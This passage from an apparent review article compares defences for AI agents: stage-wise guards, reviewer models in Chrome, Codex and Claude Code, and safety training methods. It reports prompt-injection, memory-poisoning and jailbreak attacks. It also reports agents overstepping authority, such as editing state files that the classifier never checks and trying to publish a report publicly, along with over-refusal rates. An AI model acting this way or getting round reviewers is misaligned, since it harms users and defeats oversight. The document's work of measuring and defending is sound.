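Repeated tasks also give an attacker more chances. If a safeguard stops 95% of attacks and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 14 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. In practice, failures may not accumulate this way, because a fixed rule blocks the same attack every time. On a separate set of attacks that left evidence within each task, the older layers failed in 2.9% of runs with five tasks, 6.2% with ten and 6.2% with twenty. LoopHarness had no failures in these runs.

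Wu and colleagues also ran the arbiter's checker on the same model as the working agent. Attack success stayed at 0.1%, presumably because fixed rules made most of the important decisions. But completion of the target harmless tasks fell from 96.9% to 92.9%, mostly because false alarms led the arbiter to stop the agent too early.

None of the 18 attack variations designed with the defence in mind succeeded in the end. The system's handling of deliberate false alarms was a more serious weakness. Once certain evidence entered the risk record, the score never fell, and an attack intended only to trigger this prevented the agent from completing the full set of harmless tasks in any run.

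### Blocking and recovery at each stage

*S³* (Xiao, Wang and Sun, 2026) compared safeguards at six stages of an agent's work: reading the request, retrieving memories, planning, choosing a tool, using it and reading the result. A guard agent applied each stage's safeguard to one working agent, and both agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The tasks combine harmless and dangerous household jobs, such as putting a book on a table and then pouring water on a television. Xiao and colleagues counted a task as safely completed only if the agent did the harmless part and the system prevented the harm.

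Some safeguards protected only their own stage. The memory check cut the success rate of memory-poisoning attacks from 100% to zero but had little or no effect on the other risks. The check on tool results also eliminated the risk it targeted and did little against the others. But a set of rules at the tool-selection stage worked against five of the six risks, and an incident-response safeguard called AIR worked against all six.

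The table compares AIR alone with all six safeguards, in per cent.

| Risk | Attack success: no guard | Attack success: AIR alone | Safely completed: AIR alone | Safely completed: all six, blocking only | Safely completed: all six, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 100 | 1.5 | 68.9 | 0 | 100 |
| Poisoned memory | 100 | 0 | 76.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Tampered plan | 100 | 0.7 | 96.3 | 14.8 | 100 |
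| Wrong tool selection | 57.8 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0 | 97.8 |
| Safe plan carried out wrongly | 95.6 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Injection in a tool result | 54.8 | 2.2 | 74.8 | 8.9 | 100 |

With AIR in place, the other five safeguards could reduce attack success by at most 2.2 points. They added much more to safe completion, especially when the agent had selected the wrong tool. Xiao and colleagues explain that a late safeguard may stop the harmful action only after the attack has made the agent abandon the harmless part of its task, but an earlier safeguard can remove the attack before that happens.

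The recovery module was essential. It can delete an injected instruction from a tool result and let the agent continue, or clean up after an accident. Without it, the guard agent detected every risk, but the agent it protected almost never completed the harmless part of a task safely. Blocking came too late when the agent carried out a safe plan wrongly. In those cases, recovery could undo the damage, for example by switching off an appliance and removing spilled water, and the benchmark counted this as preventing the harm.

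One comparison gives some evidence that the guard agent changed core behaviour. After a recovery, the guard agent normally tells the working agent not to repeat the dangerous action. With tampered plans, the system intervened an average of 7.8 times per task without this guidance and once with it. For the other five risks, guidance made little difference because the working agent rarely repeated the action even without it.

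Protecting every stage required 10 to 16 safety checks per task. The near-perfect scores may also be hard to reproduce, since Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the safety rules closely matched the risks in their benchmark.

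## Reviewer agents in products: Chrome, Codex and Claude Code

After a recovery, the guard agent in *S³* told the working agent which action not to repeat. Three widely used products now work in a similar way: Google's Chrome browser, which can use Gemini to carry out tasks on websites, and the coding agents Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic. In all three, a separate model reviews the working agent's proposed actions, and the agent can try something else after a rejection.

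In the two coding products, the reviewer takes over the job of approving the agent's actions, which users often did carelessly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, although they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run without approval.

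The table compares the designs as the three companies describe them. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach.

| | Chrome | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | User Alignment Critic | Auto-review | Auto mode's classifier |
| What it reviews | Each proposed browser action | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Shell commands, web requests and other actions that no fixed rule already allows |
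| What it reads | The user's goal and metadata about the action | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls |
| What it doesn't read | Unfiltered web content | The agent's hidden reasoning | The agent's messages and most tool results |
| When the user takes over | After repeated failures | After 3 rejections in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | After 3 rejections in a row, or 20 in a session |

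### Chrome: less context, less exposure

Chrome's planner has to read web pages to choose its next action, so a malicious page can mislead it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks whether each action serves the user's goal before the browser carries it out. If the critic vetoes an action, it sends feedback to the planner, which makes a new plan.

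Suppose the user wants a T-shirt, and a customer review on the shop's page contains a hidden instruction to send the user's address to another site. The planner reads the review and may follow the instruction. The critic never reads the review, so it only has to notice that the other site has nothing to do with buying a T-shirt. But if the planner chooses a shirt that the page describes as a child's size, the critic may see only an ordinary purchase from the right shop. Parker accepts that the critic has less context but argues that it also has a simpler job. The critic is also not completely isolated from the page, because the proposals it reviews come from a planner that has read it.

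Other limits apply whatever the critic decides. Chrome restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task, and the full design separates sites that the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type. The first version tracked only the second group. A variant of the critic helps decide which new sites to admit, so this boundary depends partly on a model's judgment. Fixed checks restrict the web addresses that the model can generate and require the user's confirmation before the agent visits sensitive sites such as banks. The agent has no direct access to saved passwords. Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" for permission before making a purchase or sending a message.

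Google hasn't published success rates for the critic. Parker says that engineers use automated attacks to measure the attack success rate after each change, and Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, writes that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", but neither gives figures. The design is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how many attacks it stops or how many legitimate actions it vetoes.

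### Codex: a second agent at the sandbox boundary

By default, Codex can read files, edit those in chosen folders and run local commands, without network access. It has to request approval before doing anything else. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends these requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI's configuration guide lists the user as the default reviewer, so people have to switch Auto-review on.

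Trębacz and colleagues separated the two roles because an agent trained to finish tasks may treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether the action should run. It weighs what the user asked for against the likely damage, and can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, when the reviewer rejects an action, the working agent receives the reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. It may continue only by a materially safer route, and otherwise must stop and ask. The user can overrule a rejection for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry and may reject it again.

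Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and rejected 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have caused 720 stops instead of three, a ratio of 240, which fits the company's general estimate of about 200. If Codex had stopped after all seven rejections, the ratio would have been about 100, so recovery adds a good deal of convenience.

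Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests from March 2026. OpenAI compared its decisions with requests that users had approved, but users approve many requests without understanding them. The figure therefore shows that the reviewer rarely blocks requests, but not that the approved actions were safe.

The researchers tested safety mostly on artificial cases. Auto-review rejected 90.3% of overeager actions, in which an agent exceeds its authority while trying to help. It rejected 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running hostile code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When the test also covered destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%, although the researchers thought many of the extra misses weren't serious. On a third benchmark, Auto-review rejected at least one action in 96.1% of dangerous runs. This is an easier standard, because a run counts as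 caught even if Auto-review approved other harmful actions in it.

Auto-review reads tool results, which gives it more context than Chrome's critic but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written. Trębacz and colleagues found cases, in tests by people and automated attackers, where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

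When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI therefore also sets fixed limits that apply even if the reviewer makes a mistake. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Rules allow or block particular commands, and staff can't override the settings that administrators enforce.

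### Claude Code: what a confirming second stage costs

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature in March 2026 as a research preview on one business plan. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Tools that only read or search run without review. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model with fixed instructions. Its first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the first stage decides to block the action, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.

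The classifier doesn't read the agent's own messages, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't read most tool results, where hostile text usually arrives. A separate probe scans those results and adds a warning for the working agent if they look like an attack. Anthropic tried giving the classifier both the messages and the results, but it did worse on overeager actions. The company has since given it selected facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

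The table shows Anthropic's launch figures, in per cent.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Dangerous actions missed, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6 | 17 |
| Dangerous actions missed, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8 | 5.7 |

The second stage released about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage would have blocked, and about 11% of the overeager ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would catch 93 of them and block about 8,490 harmless actions. Both stages together would catch 83 and block about 400 harmless actions. Adding the second stage would therefore let through ten additional dangerous actions and prevent roughly 8,100 interruptions. That is probably a good trade for everyday coding, but not if one of those ten actions deletes a production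 database.

The 17% is also a rough estimate, based on nine misses out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

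When an action is rejected, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path rather than a way around the block. Anthropic designed the classifier in auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets outside, even if the user asks, but the classifier still has to recognise that an action would do this. Claude Code also has a sandbox that enforces its limits without relying on a model's judgment, but users have to configure it.

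Claude Code can divide work among several agents, which creates the problem of lost context described earlier. Within a subagent, the coordinator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task looks authorised. Anthropic's classifier therefore compares the instruction with the user's own words before the coordinator delegates it. A second check covers the subagent's full record of actions when the subagent returns its results. If this check finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results instead of discarding them.

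### Reviewers compared with people

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed, so using both would have blocked 943.

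Fatigue seems to explain part of the gap. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. But the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so a careful engineer on a live system might do much better. The planted command was also unrelated to the work in progress, which probably made it easier for a classifier to catch than a plausible overreach by the agent. The study is strong evidence that auto mode works better than people approving prompts out of habit, but Anthropic still recommends that people review actions on important production systems.

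Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also don't measure the rate of harm across all sessions, only across flagged ones.

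Two outside firms tested auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research, a British safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic never received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

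In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and Codex. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The test therefore gives better evidence of added protection from OpenAI's reviewer than from Anthropic's. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, not against either reviewer, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

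### Why the reviewers miss more when requests are vague

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete old files and code branches. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, and forbidden targets closely resembled permitted ones. Claude Code attempted 142 actions that exceeded its authority, and 115 of them (81.0%) went ahead.

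This is far above Anthropic's 17%, partly because the classifier never checked some of the actions. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it sometimes edited the file that recorded the system's state, and auto mode allows edits inside a project without that check. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. Among the actions it checked, the classifier missed 64 of the 91 it should have blocked (70.3%) and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

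Most of the remaining difference comes from the test cases. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had later flagged it. Ji and colleagues built cases at the exact limit of what the user had permitted, where a command to delete a coworker's file looks much like a command to delete one of the user's own. They say the two rates aren't comparable.

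In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Alibaba's coding agent, Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer missed 54% of the forbidden actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. The Claude Code figure is based on only 24 actions, and repeated reviews of them missed between 10 and 16.

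Yang and colleagues then found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool result. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files in a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so, and no reviewer could have known that rule. Still, Anthropic's instructions treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised, and its list of actions to block includes guessing which job a user wants to cancel. By that standard, a reviewer should have stopped many of these actions without knowing the exact rule.

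The researchers next added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. They had the reviewers judge the recorded actions again and also reran the complete tasks. All figures are percentages.

| Product | Forbidden actions missed: original request | Missed: rule stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Blocked: rule stated | Tasks ending correctly: original request | Ending correctly: rule stated |
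|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67 | 8 | 42 | 2 | 25 | 94 |
| Codex | 92 | 20–26 | 10 | 3 | 34 | 99 |
| Qwen Code | 80 | 20 | 29 | 2 | 21 | 49 |

Stating the rule made the reviewers stricter with forbidden actions and more lenient with permitted ones. A stronger reviewer model didn't reliably help. In Codex, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84. In Claude Code, they fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give any verdict in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block.

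The same tests also measured the effect of hiding tool results from a reviewer. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner appears in an earlier result. Across nine models run with the same procedure, reviewers that knew the rule missed 60% of forbidden cancellations when they couldn't read the results and 4% when they could. Without a stated rule, showing reviewers the results did not reduce misses overall, which may be why Anthropic saw no benefit from it. A reviewer apparently needs both the rule and the facts to apply it to, but letting it read tool results also exposes it to any hostile text they contain.

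Codex's reviewer also approved some forbidden actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. In one run with the rules stated, it gave 76 forbidden actions that rating. It blocked all 46 it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, nearly always on the grounds that the action was small or reversible. A user who sets a limit may not want the reviewer to weigh it against convenience.

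### A supervisor for a shop

A supervising agent can also share the weaknesses of the agent it supervises. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's offices run by Claudius, an agent based on Claude. Staff had talked Claudius into giving away goods and selling at a loss. In the second phase, Anthropic added a "CEO" agent that set targets, and financial decisions needed its approval.

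Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the CEO agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. The shop's finances improved, but Anthropic had also changed the model, tools and instructions, and it concluded that the CEO "wasn't much help". Both agents ran on the same model. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that American law forbids such contracts.

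Anthropic had more success when it prompted Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a customer, which made its offers more realistic. The experiment had no control group, but the results suggest that a better routine for the working agent is worth trying before adding a supervisor.

### Does a veto change what the agent does next?

Feedback after a veto probably changes an agent's behaviour for the rest of a task. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of the rejections. In an example from Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode rejected this and asked the user what to do.

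These reports don't isolate the effect of the explanation, since an agent blocked without one may also try something else. A new approach that satisfies the reviewer isn't necessarily safer, either. OpenAI watches for agents that try to game Auto-review but gives no figures. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, Claude Code pursued the same goal after its restart commands were blocked, retrying them one at a time. Many of those restarts were legitimate, so persistence did no harm in those cases.

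*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial contrast. The researchers ran 12 coding agents under strict security limits that the agents met only as ordinary system errors, with no reviewer and no reasons. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16% to 167%. The additional failures were mostly agents that ran out of time or produced wrong solutions, not agents that stopped early. Explanations might have saved some of that effort, but the researchers didn't test this, and the limits made 7 of the 89 tasks impossible.

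The *S³* results on tampered plans are stronger evidence that guidance helps. In the products, any such effect is narrow. Only 7 of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's sample led to a rejection, and the agent got feedback only after it had proposed the action. None of the three companies describes using the feedback in later tasks, so the agent may well propose the same action again.

Clearly stating the permitted scope at the start had a larger effect. When Yang and colleagues did this in a rerun of the 128 tasks on all three coding agents, the agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs, so the reviewers had nothing to veto. However, the researchers took those rules from the answer key, while real users would have to know what limits they want to set well enough to write them down.

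## Training safety into the agents instead of adding a role

Unlike limits stated at the start of a task, training changes the model's weights, so the agent should behave safely even without a reviewer or a reminder in its prompt. Large developers already train their models this way, which is probably why GPT-5.4 completed almost no harmful tasks however its work was divided. Most published experiments on agents that use tools involve much smaller models, but they show in detail what training changes.

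### Learning when to act, check or refuse

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to work in a loop called MOSAIC. At each step, the agent writes a plan. It can then write a separate safety check of whether the action could do harm, expose private data, change permissions or be impossible to undo, and it learns during training when to use this check. Finally, it calls a tool, answers the user or refuses. A refusal is a tool call that includes a written reason and ends the task.

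In training, the agent attempts each task four times. A judge model compares every pair of attempts, including the intermediate steps, and picks the safer and more appropriate one or declares a tie. Each attempt i then gets

score(i) = sum of P(i, j) over the other three attempts j,

where P(i, j) is 1 if the judge prefers i, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers j. Suppose the log-file agent once deletes only the old logs after checking their dates, once deletes them without checking, once refuses, and once wipes the folder. If the judge ranks them in that order but ties the middle two, the scores are 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Training makes attempts with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. Smaller terms reward correct formatting and penalise very long turns.

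A judge that only labelled each attempt acceptable or unacceptable would give less guidance. Once the agent had stopped wiping folders, all four attempts might be labelled acceptable, and training could no longer favour the careful one.

The table shows the agents' results, before and after training, on tests they had not seen. All figures run from 0 to 1, and the harm score measures how far the agent got with harmful tasks.

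| Model | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Injections in tool results that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed (separate test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.74 → 0.87 | 0.13 → 0.15 | 0.40 → 0.33 | 0.90 → 0.84 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.13 → 0.23 | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.85 |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 0.94 → 0.88 | 0.43 → 0.19 | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.78 → 0.91 |
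| Qwen3 30B | 0.02 → 0.03 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.34 → 0.39 | 0.30 → 0.18 | 0.84 → 0.79 |

Training didn't make every agent safer. Phi-4, which had refused 43% of harmless tasks before training, became more useful but also more harmful. Qwen2.5's safety improved the most. Agarwal and colleagues repeated Qwen2.5's training six times with the same settings, and its harm score ranged from 0.03 to 0.15, always below the untrained model's 0.18. Its apparent loss on harmless tasks was probably due to chance, since the six repeats averaged 0.92 on those tasks.

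The researchers also trained Qwen2.5 without the separate safety check, so that any thinking about safety had to happen in the plan. Refusal of harmful tasks fell from 0.87 to 0.59, well outside the range of the repeated runs, but the harm score rose only from 0.09 to 0.12, within that range. The agent did less harm in the harmful tasks it accepted, and fewer injections in tool results succeeded (0.24, against 0.33 with the check). The check therefore makes this model refuse more often, but its effect on harm is uncertain. It may also matter less for models that already reason at length. After training, Qwen3 4B used the check on 0.1% of turns and did its safety reasoning in its ordinary thinking.

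Agents can get some of the benefit without training. When Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o the MOSAIC instructions and the refusal tool, its harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07, but it also began to refuse 19% of harmless tasks. *Spider-Sense* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise relies on instructions in the prompt for its "intrinsic" defence.

### Separate rewards for tools, arguments, answers and helpfulness

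MOSAIC's judge gives one overall preference. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, instead score four things separately: whether the agent used safe tools, whether it gave those tools safe inputs (their "arguments"), whether its final response was safe, and whether it helped the user. For each training task, GPT-5.1 writes a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, and ordinary code checks nearly all of them. If r_i is the score in dimension i and w_i is its weight, then

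r_i = 2 × (weighted share of criteria met) − 1

reward = (sum of w_i × r_i) / (sum of w_i).

Suppose the log-file agent uses the right deletion tool, gives it too broad a path, accurately reports what it did and frees the disk space. With equal weights and one criterion per dimension, the scores are 1, −1, 1 and 1, and the reward is 0.5. A correct path would raise the reward to 1. The agent can therefore learn that the path was the problem, whereas from a single verdict of "unsafe" it might learn to avoid deleting anything.

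On Qwen3 8B, this training cut the average risk score across four safety tests from 52.7% to 15.9%, but tool-calling accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. Loye and colleagues also trained the same model with simpler rewards. A fixed rule that rewarded refusing harmful requests and using safe tools for the others reduced risk to 24.2%. Training the agent with a guard model, which is designed as a filter, to judge each attempt safe or unsafe reduced risk to 26.0%.

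The advantage of the detailed rewards was much smaller on Qwen3 14B, where risk was 24.8% with RUBAS and 26.4% with the fixed rule. On a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, RUBAS cut risk from 37.1% to 28.2%, while both simpler rewards made the model produce repetitive text or stop calling tools. After RUBAS training, direct prompt injections still succeeded between 47% and 78% of the time across the three models.

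Removing only the score for safe responses lowered the overall safety score on Qwen3 8B by 12.0 points. Removing only the score for safe arguments raised measured safety by 6.2 points but lowered tool-calling accuracy by 3.8 points, so that dimension seems to help the agent act correctly rather than refrain from acting.

In one published example, a user asked the agent to "clear unnecessary files". Most of the agents trained by other methods deleted files, but the RUBAS agent identified the risk and asked the user to confirm. This is safer and more useful than MOSAIC's refusal, which ends the task. The checklists share a drawback with filters, because GPT-5.1 has to anticipate what could go wrong in each training task.

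### Does the safety survive further training?

Safety trained into a model is harder for an operator to switch off than a separate safety agent, but it can weaken when a developer retrains the model to make it more useful. Retraining the working agent doesn't change a separate safety agent's weights or instructions. At worst, the safety agent becomes less suited to the working agent's new behavior.

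*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests were legitimate but risky. For example, a user asks the agent to give a patient "a larger dosage" of a diabetes drug without saying how much. Before safety training, Qwen2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record, but afterwards it asked the user for the dose.

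Plaut trained each model first for safety and then for helpfulness, using pairs of better and worse attempts. Let S be the safety score after safety training alone, H the score after helpfulness training alone, and SH the score after both in that order. Then

persistence = (SH − H) / (S − H).

On average, 84% of the gain survived, with results for individual models and settings between 64% and 105%. If S were 2.5 and H were 1.5 on the 3-point scale, for example, 84% would correspond to an SH of 2.34. One language model's scores guided the training and a different one graded the results on held-out tasks, so the models hadn't just learned to get high scores from one particular grader.

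Helpfulness didn't last nearly as well. When Plaut reversed the order and trained for helpfulness first, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived on average. Safety may be unusually durable, or the helpfulness training may have been weak, which Plaut couldn't rule out. Safety and helpfulness also traded off across the experiments (R² = 0.77), and training for both at once gave a result on the same trend line. Yet GPT-5.1 scored high on both without any of this training, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

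In most earlier research, models lost safety more easily than in Plaut's. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) warns that every round of fine-tuning risks weakening safety, even when the data are harmless. The earlier research mostly measured whether models refused harmful requests, while Plaut's tasks mainly required the agent to ask or investigate before acting, so both findings may be right.

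The method of later training also affects how much a model's behaviour changes. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on mathematics and programming and measured 15 kinds of behaviour before and after. When the models learned by imitating worked solutions, the scores moved by 4.96 percentage points on average, and one fell by 26 points. When they learned by trial and error with automatically checked answers, the average change was 1.53 points. About as many scores improved as got worse, but a developer can't know in advance which will fall, so they have to repeat the safety tests after each round of training.

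### TrajSafe: a trained companion outside the model

Developers can also train the safety agent and leave the working agent unchanged. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) introduces TrajSafe, a monitor for harm that develops over a long conversation. Llama 3.1 8B helped in 9.85% of cases when a user stated a harmful aim in one message, and in 86.36% when a simulated user pursued the same aims in stages.

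Before each answer, TrajSafe reads the conversation so far and can add an instruction to the assistant's context. It may tell the assistant to ask what the user wants the information for (probing), limit what the answer contains (shaping), steer towards a related but harmless goal (diverting) or refuse. It can also do nothing. Its training reward is

reward = 0.5 × (1 − h) + 0.5 × s,

where h is the harmfulness of the conversation and s rewards well-judged intervention. With a harmless user, s is 1 only if the monitor stays silent throughout. With a malicious user, s is 1 for one or two interventions, falls with each further one and is 0 if the monitor never intervenes.

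The table compares TrajSafe with the guardrail that allowed the least harm, OpenAI's GPT-oss-safeguard, on 132 malicious and 146 harmless conversations. All figures are percentages.

| Assistant | Harmful completions: no monitor | Guardrail | TrajSafe | Harmless users refused: no monitor | Guardrail | TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.36 | 29.55 | 9.85 | 8.90 | 55.48 | 11.64 |
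| Qwen3 4B | 42.42 | 14.39 | 0.76 | 21.23 | 62.33 | 21.92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.39 | 6.06 | 0.76 | 12.33 | 53.42 | 15.07 |

TrajSafe did better on both measures with all three assistants. It also added less delay. With Llama, it raised the time per turn from 9.6 to 12.9 seconds, while the guardrail raised it to 18.3. But when the guardrail flagged something in this test, the system only added a standard warning to the assistant's context. The assistant could still answer, so the guardrail wasn't working as a filter. A guardrail that blocked every flagged message would probably have let less harm through but still turned away many harmless users. The result therefore supports specific advice over a standard warning more strongly than it supports advice over blocking.

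An untrained monitor with the same job as TrajSafe was much less effective. It left Llama's harm rate at 54.55%, even though it intervened on 80% of turns, compared with 40% for TrajSafe.

TrajSafe doesn't fully fit either category. Like a filter, it is separate from the assistant and leaves the assistant's weights unchanged, so Llama's harm rate would presumably return to about 86% without it. But it acts before the assistant writes anything and changes the response, which a filter can't do. In that respect it resembles PsySafe's doctor agent, except that it makes a new decision at every turn.

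Guo and colleagues also measured how safety training can affect a model's general knowledge. A version of Qwen3 4B that its developers had trained for safety scored 63.1% on a general knowledge test, compared with 72.1% for the ordinary version and 71.9% for the ordinary version with TrajSafe. They didn't report how safe the safety-trained version was in the harmful conversations, so the comparison shows the difference in knowledge but not in safety. The harmful conversations used simulated users who did not adapt to the monitor, and the assistants had no tools.

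### Training several agents together

The adviser and the agent it advises can also learn at the same time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, trained a feedback agent alongside a conversation agent. The conversation agent's answer scores 1 if it is safe and doesn't refuse needlessly, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's main reward is

improvement = score of the revised answer − score of the answer before feedback.

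The trained agent gets a reward of 1 when its feedback turns a dangerous answer into a safe one, and −1 when it spoils a good answer. Unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on a set of jailbreaks, and needless refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on harmless questions that sound dangerous. Detailed feedback was important, since the agent's comments worked better than a fixed sentence that correctly stated whether an answer was unsafe or a needless refusal.

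Late in the joint training, most of the conversation agent's first answers were safe and helpful before any feedback. The agent's core behaviour had changed, and the change might last if a developer removed the feedback agent.

*AdvEvo-MARL* describes a way to protect a team without a dedicated safety agent. Pan and colleagues trained teams of three working agents against attackers that also learned. The attackers earned rewards for jailbreaks that made the team produce something harmful. The working agents earned rewards for safe and correct work, judged on both their own messages and the team's final answer. Training against attackers that kept changing protected the team better than training against a fixed set of attacks, and training the agents as a team worked better than training them separately.

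The researchers compared these teams with the Challenger instruction and the Inspector agent. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for agents built on Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over the team structures and tasks.

| Attack | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent given a malicious personality | 24.1 | 14.2 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Hostile text inserted between agents | 24.9 | 15.4 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
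| Hostile text in the user's instructions | 27.6 | 25.1 | 10.5 | 6.2 |

The trained teams, including those with the smaller 3B agents, had lower attack success rates than the Inspector in 37 of 42 comparisons, often by only a few percentage points. The abstract compares rates below 20% for the trained teams with rates of up to 38.33% for other defences, but the 38.33% figure is the Challenger's. The Inspector's worst rate was 19.1%, close to the trained teams' worst of 17.7%.

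The trained teams also did worse than the Inspector on one measure of intermediate behaviour. With a malicious personality in a chain of 7B agents, 19.1% of agents in the trained team behaved unsafely at some point, compared with 2.7% under the Inspector. The trained team still usually kept the harm out of its final answer.

This comparison doesn't settle whether safety works better inside the working agents or in a separate one, because the working agents had safety training and the Inspector had none. A trained Inspector would have made the comparison fairer. *Evo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of this method, doesn't settle the question either, since it compares trained agents only with untrained ones. The later results do show that training can replace an added guard in these tests with little loss of ability. The 3B agents lost at most 3% in accuracy on ordinary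 tasks, and the 7B agents improved slightly.

### What training costs

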